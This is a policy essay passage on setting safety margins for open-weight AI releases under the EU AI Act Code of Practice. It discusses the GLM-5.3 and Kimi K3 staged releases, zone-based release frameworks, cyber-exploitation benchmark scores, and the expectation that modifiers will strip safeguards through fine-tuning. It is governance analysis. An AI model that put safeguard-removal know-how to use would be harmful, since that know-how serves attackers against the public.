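The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice for complying with the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code has companies set risk tiers and estimate when they expect one of their models to exceed the highest tier that any of their models has reached. Companies may give these estimates as probability distributions and use joint forecasts with other companies. To set a margin, a releaser needs the same kind of forecast for other companies' models. If companies shared their estimates, a releaser could predict much better when stronger teachers would appear.

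According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the full risk assessment just before release must quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps in earlier tests and possible weaknesses in safeguards. Accounting for weaknesses in safeguards is demanding for open weights, because a releaser should expect somebody to remove the safeguards.

The code also requires tests to reflect what people misusing the model could do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites fine-tuning as one of the methods the code lists for this. In the invented example, such a test would give 40 instead of 30, but 40 would still be only the release-day score.

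There is a good argument that the safety margin should cover later teachers too. Under the chapter's precautionary principle, companies should extrapolate the current course of research and development when they identify systemic risks, which will lead them to expect stronger teachers. The chapter's principle of cooperation also mentions people who modify models downstream. But both principles are general, and the precautionary principle concerns which risks to consider, so it doesn't determine how many points to allow. An outline for company safety frameworks from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is based partly on the code and lists "appropriate safety margins" among the qualities of good testing.

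The Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI go further in their framework for open weights. As Tse and colleagues explain there, a developer should judge the upper envelope of what a well-resourced modifier could extract, and then place the model in one of three zones:

- In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious modification, and the developer may publish the weights.
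- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further protection, so the developer releases the model in stages, restricts it to approved users or offers it through its own service.
- In the red zone, the model has crossed a line that the framework treats as unacceptable, and the developer suspends the release.

The framework doesn't say over what period to estimate the upper envelope, and in the invented example the choice changes the result. The envelope is 40 on release day, which might qualify as green, but 65 over two years, which is over the threshold. Two of the framework's recommendations favour the longer period. It tells developers to consider a range of possible modified versions, and it warns that a comparison with other models on release day doesn't establish how much harm a release could cause later. But it bases the acceptable level of risk on society's resilience at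 the time of release, although people may misuse the weights years afterwards.

The yellow zone suits a model that passes on release day but would fail with a plausible later teacher. The developer can still reverse its decision if it offers such a model through its own service. Letting approved users download the weights is riskier, because one of them could leak a copy, which would be as irreversible as publishing the weights.

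### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of their approach. Z.AI built the model and helped write the framework, so this is a developer's account of its own conduct. The company announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. According to Axios, Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were released.

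Moonshot AI had done something similar with Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 16 July as the release date and 27 July as the deadline for publishing the weights, which left eleven days for outside testing.

Delays of this length help a developer find dangers that exist on release day, but not predict how much the model's capability will grow over the following two years. GLM-5.3 is evidence of how fast that growth can be. Lambert dates the release of GLM-5.2 to 22 June 2026. GLM-5.3, which Z.AI announced 53 days later, uses the same base model and scored 30 points higher on ExploitBench. The *GLM-5.3* model card also reports a rise from 29 solved tasks to 105 on another test of exploiting software flaws, which has 869 tasks and a two-hour limit. If ExploitBench had been the hazard test for GLM-5.2, Z.AI would have needed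 a 30-point margin to cover the first eight weeks alone.

Few modifiers could have achieved this themselves, because Z.AI had its own training methods and computing power. But the company later published the improved weights, so anyone could use them. Hugging Face's page for the model shows about 410,000 downloads in a month.

The rules in the first table could require very different margins for these 30 points. Lambert thinks distillation was not the major factor, and notes that a developer can't simply distil the training environments behind such gains. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Z.AI used AI agents to build many of the environments and a separate agent to grade the results. It doesn't identify the models behind those agents. A rule that excludes stronger teachers would still require a margin for the whole gain if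 they were Z.AI's own earlier models, but a smaller one if Z.AI used a stronger outside model.

According to the DeepLearning.AI article, the two institutes found that Kimi K3 could not execute arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. This suggests that Kimi K3 was well below the closed models, but a score of zero doesn't show how much more training it would need to reach the threshold. On a graded version of the benchmark that also counts partial progress, Z.AI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32.2. A releaser needs graded scores to set a margin, because a test that counts only complete success can stay at zero until shortly before the model becomes dangerous.

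### Whether allowing for later teachers would end open release

Supporters of open models can object that a releaser would be responsible for all the future progress of every other AI company. Capable models would fail first, since they usually learn most from good teachers, and over a long enough period almost no useful model could pass. In the invented example, full coverage over two years already requires a shipped score below 25 if growth stays the same, and over four years the release fails under both tolerances in the table.

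Withholding models would also have drawbacks. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach involving OpenAI's models after safeguards prevented American frontier models from helping. Z.AI claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 of high or critical severity. Lambert predicts that if GLM-5.3 doesn't spread these capabilities, another model will.

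Nobody can recall published weights, so a releaser can allow for later teachers only before release. Three days after GLM-5.3 was announced, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with open models, which is a reason for some caution about his warning but doesn't refute it.

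Irreversibility is a good reason to count later teachers, but it doesn't determine how much risk to accept. A release with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is as irreversible as one with a 20% chance. The objection therefore rules out a rule that covers every teacher anyone might ever build, but it doesn't justify leaving later teachers out, because the releaser can limit its forecast to a stated period, to teachers that modifiers could plausibly use and to a stated chance of crossing the threshold. The hazard test also covers only severe harms, so a small model with little ability in biology or cyberattacks could pass easily. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open models near the frontier in dangerous fields.

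A releaser that fails can try to reduce $g$ instead of giving up on the release. Filtering hazardous material from the original training data is the best-tested method, though its success varies. Tse and colleagues mention an attempt to confine selected capabilities to separate parts of a model, which the developer can leave out of the release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

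Casper and colleagues discuss ways to give people partial access to a model without publishing all of its weights. A developer could keep some layers on its own servers, but attackers can easily reconstruct the private portion if it is small. Encryption that lets a model run without revealing its weights is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. For a large model, access through the developer's own service is still the most practical alternative.

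The releaser should not choose the tolerance alone, because it doesn't bear most of the harm. Suppose a model has a margin of 30 points and there is a 20% chance of a strong teacher. Releasing it would bring benefits worth 10, all to the releaser, and crossing the threshold would do the public harm worth 100. Society's tolerance is then 10%, which requires a margin of 35 points, so the releaser should withhold the weights. But if the releaser expects to bear only 40 of the 100, it calculates a tolerance of 25%, which requires only 18 points, and it publishes.
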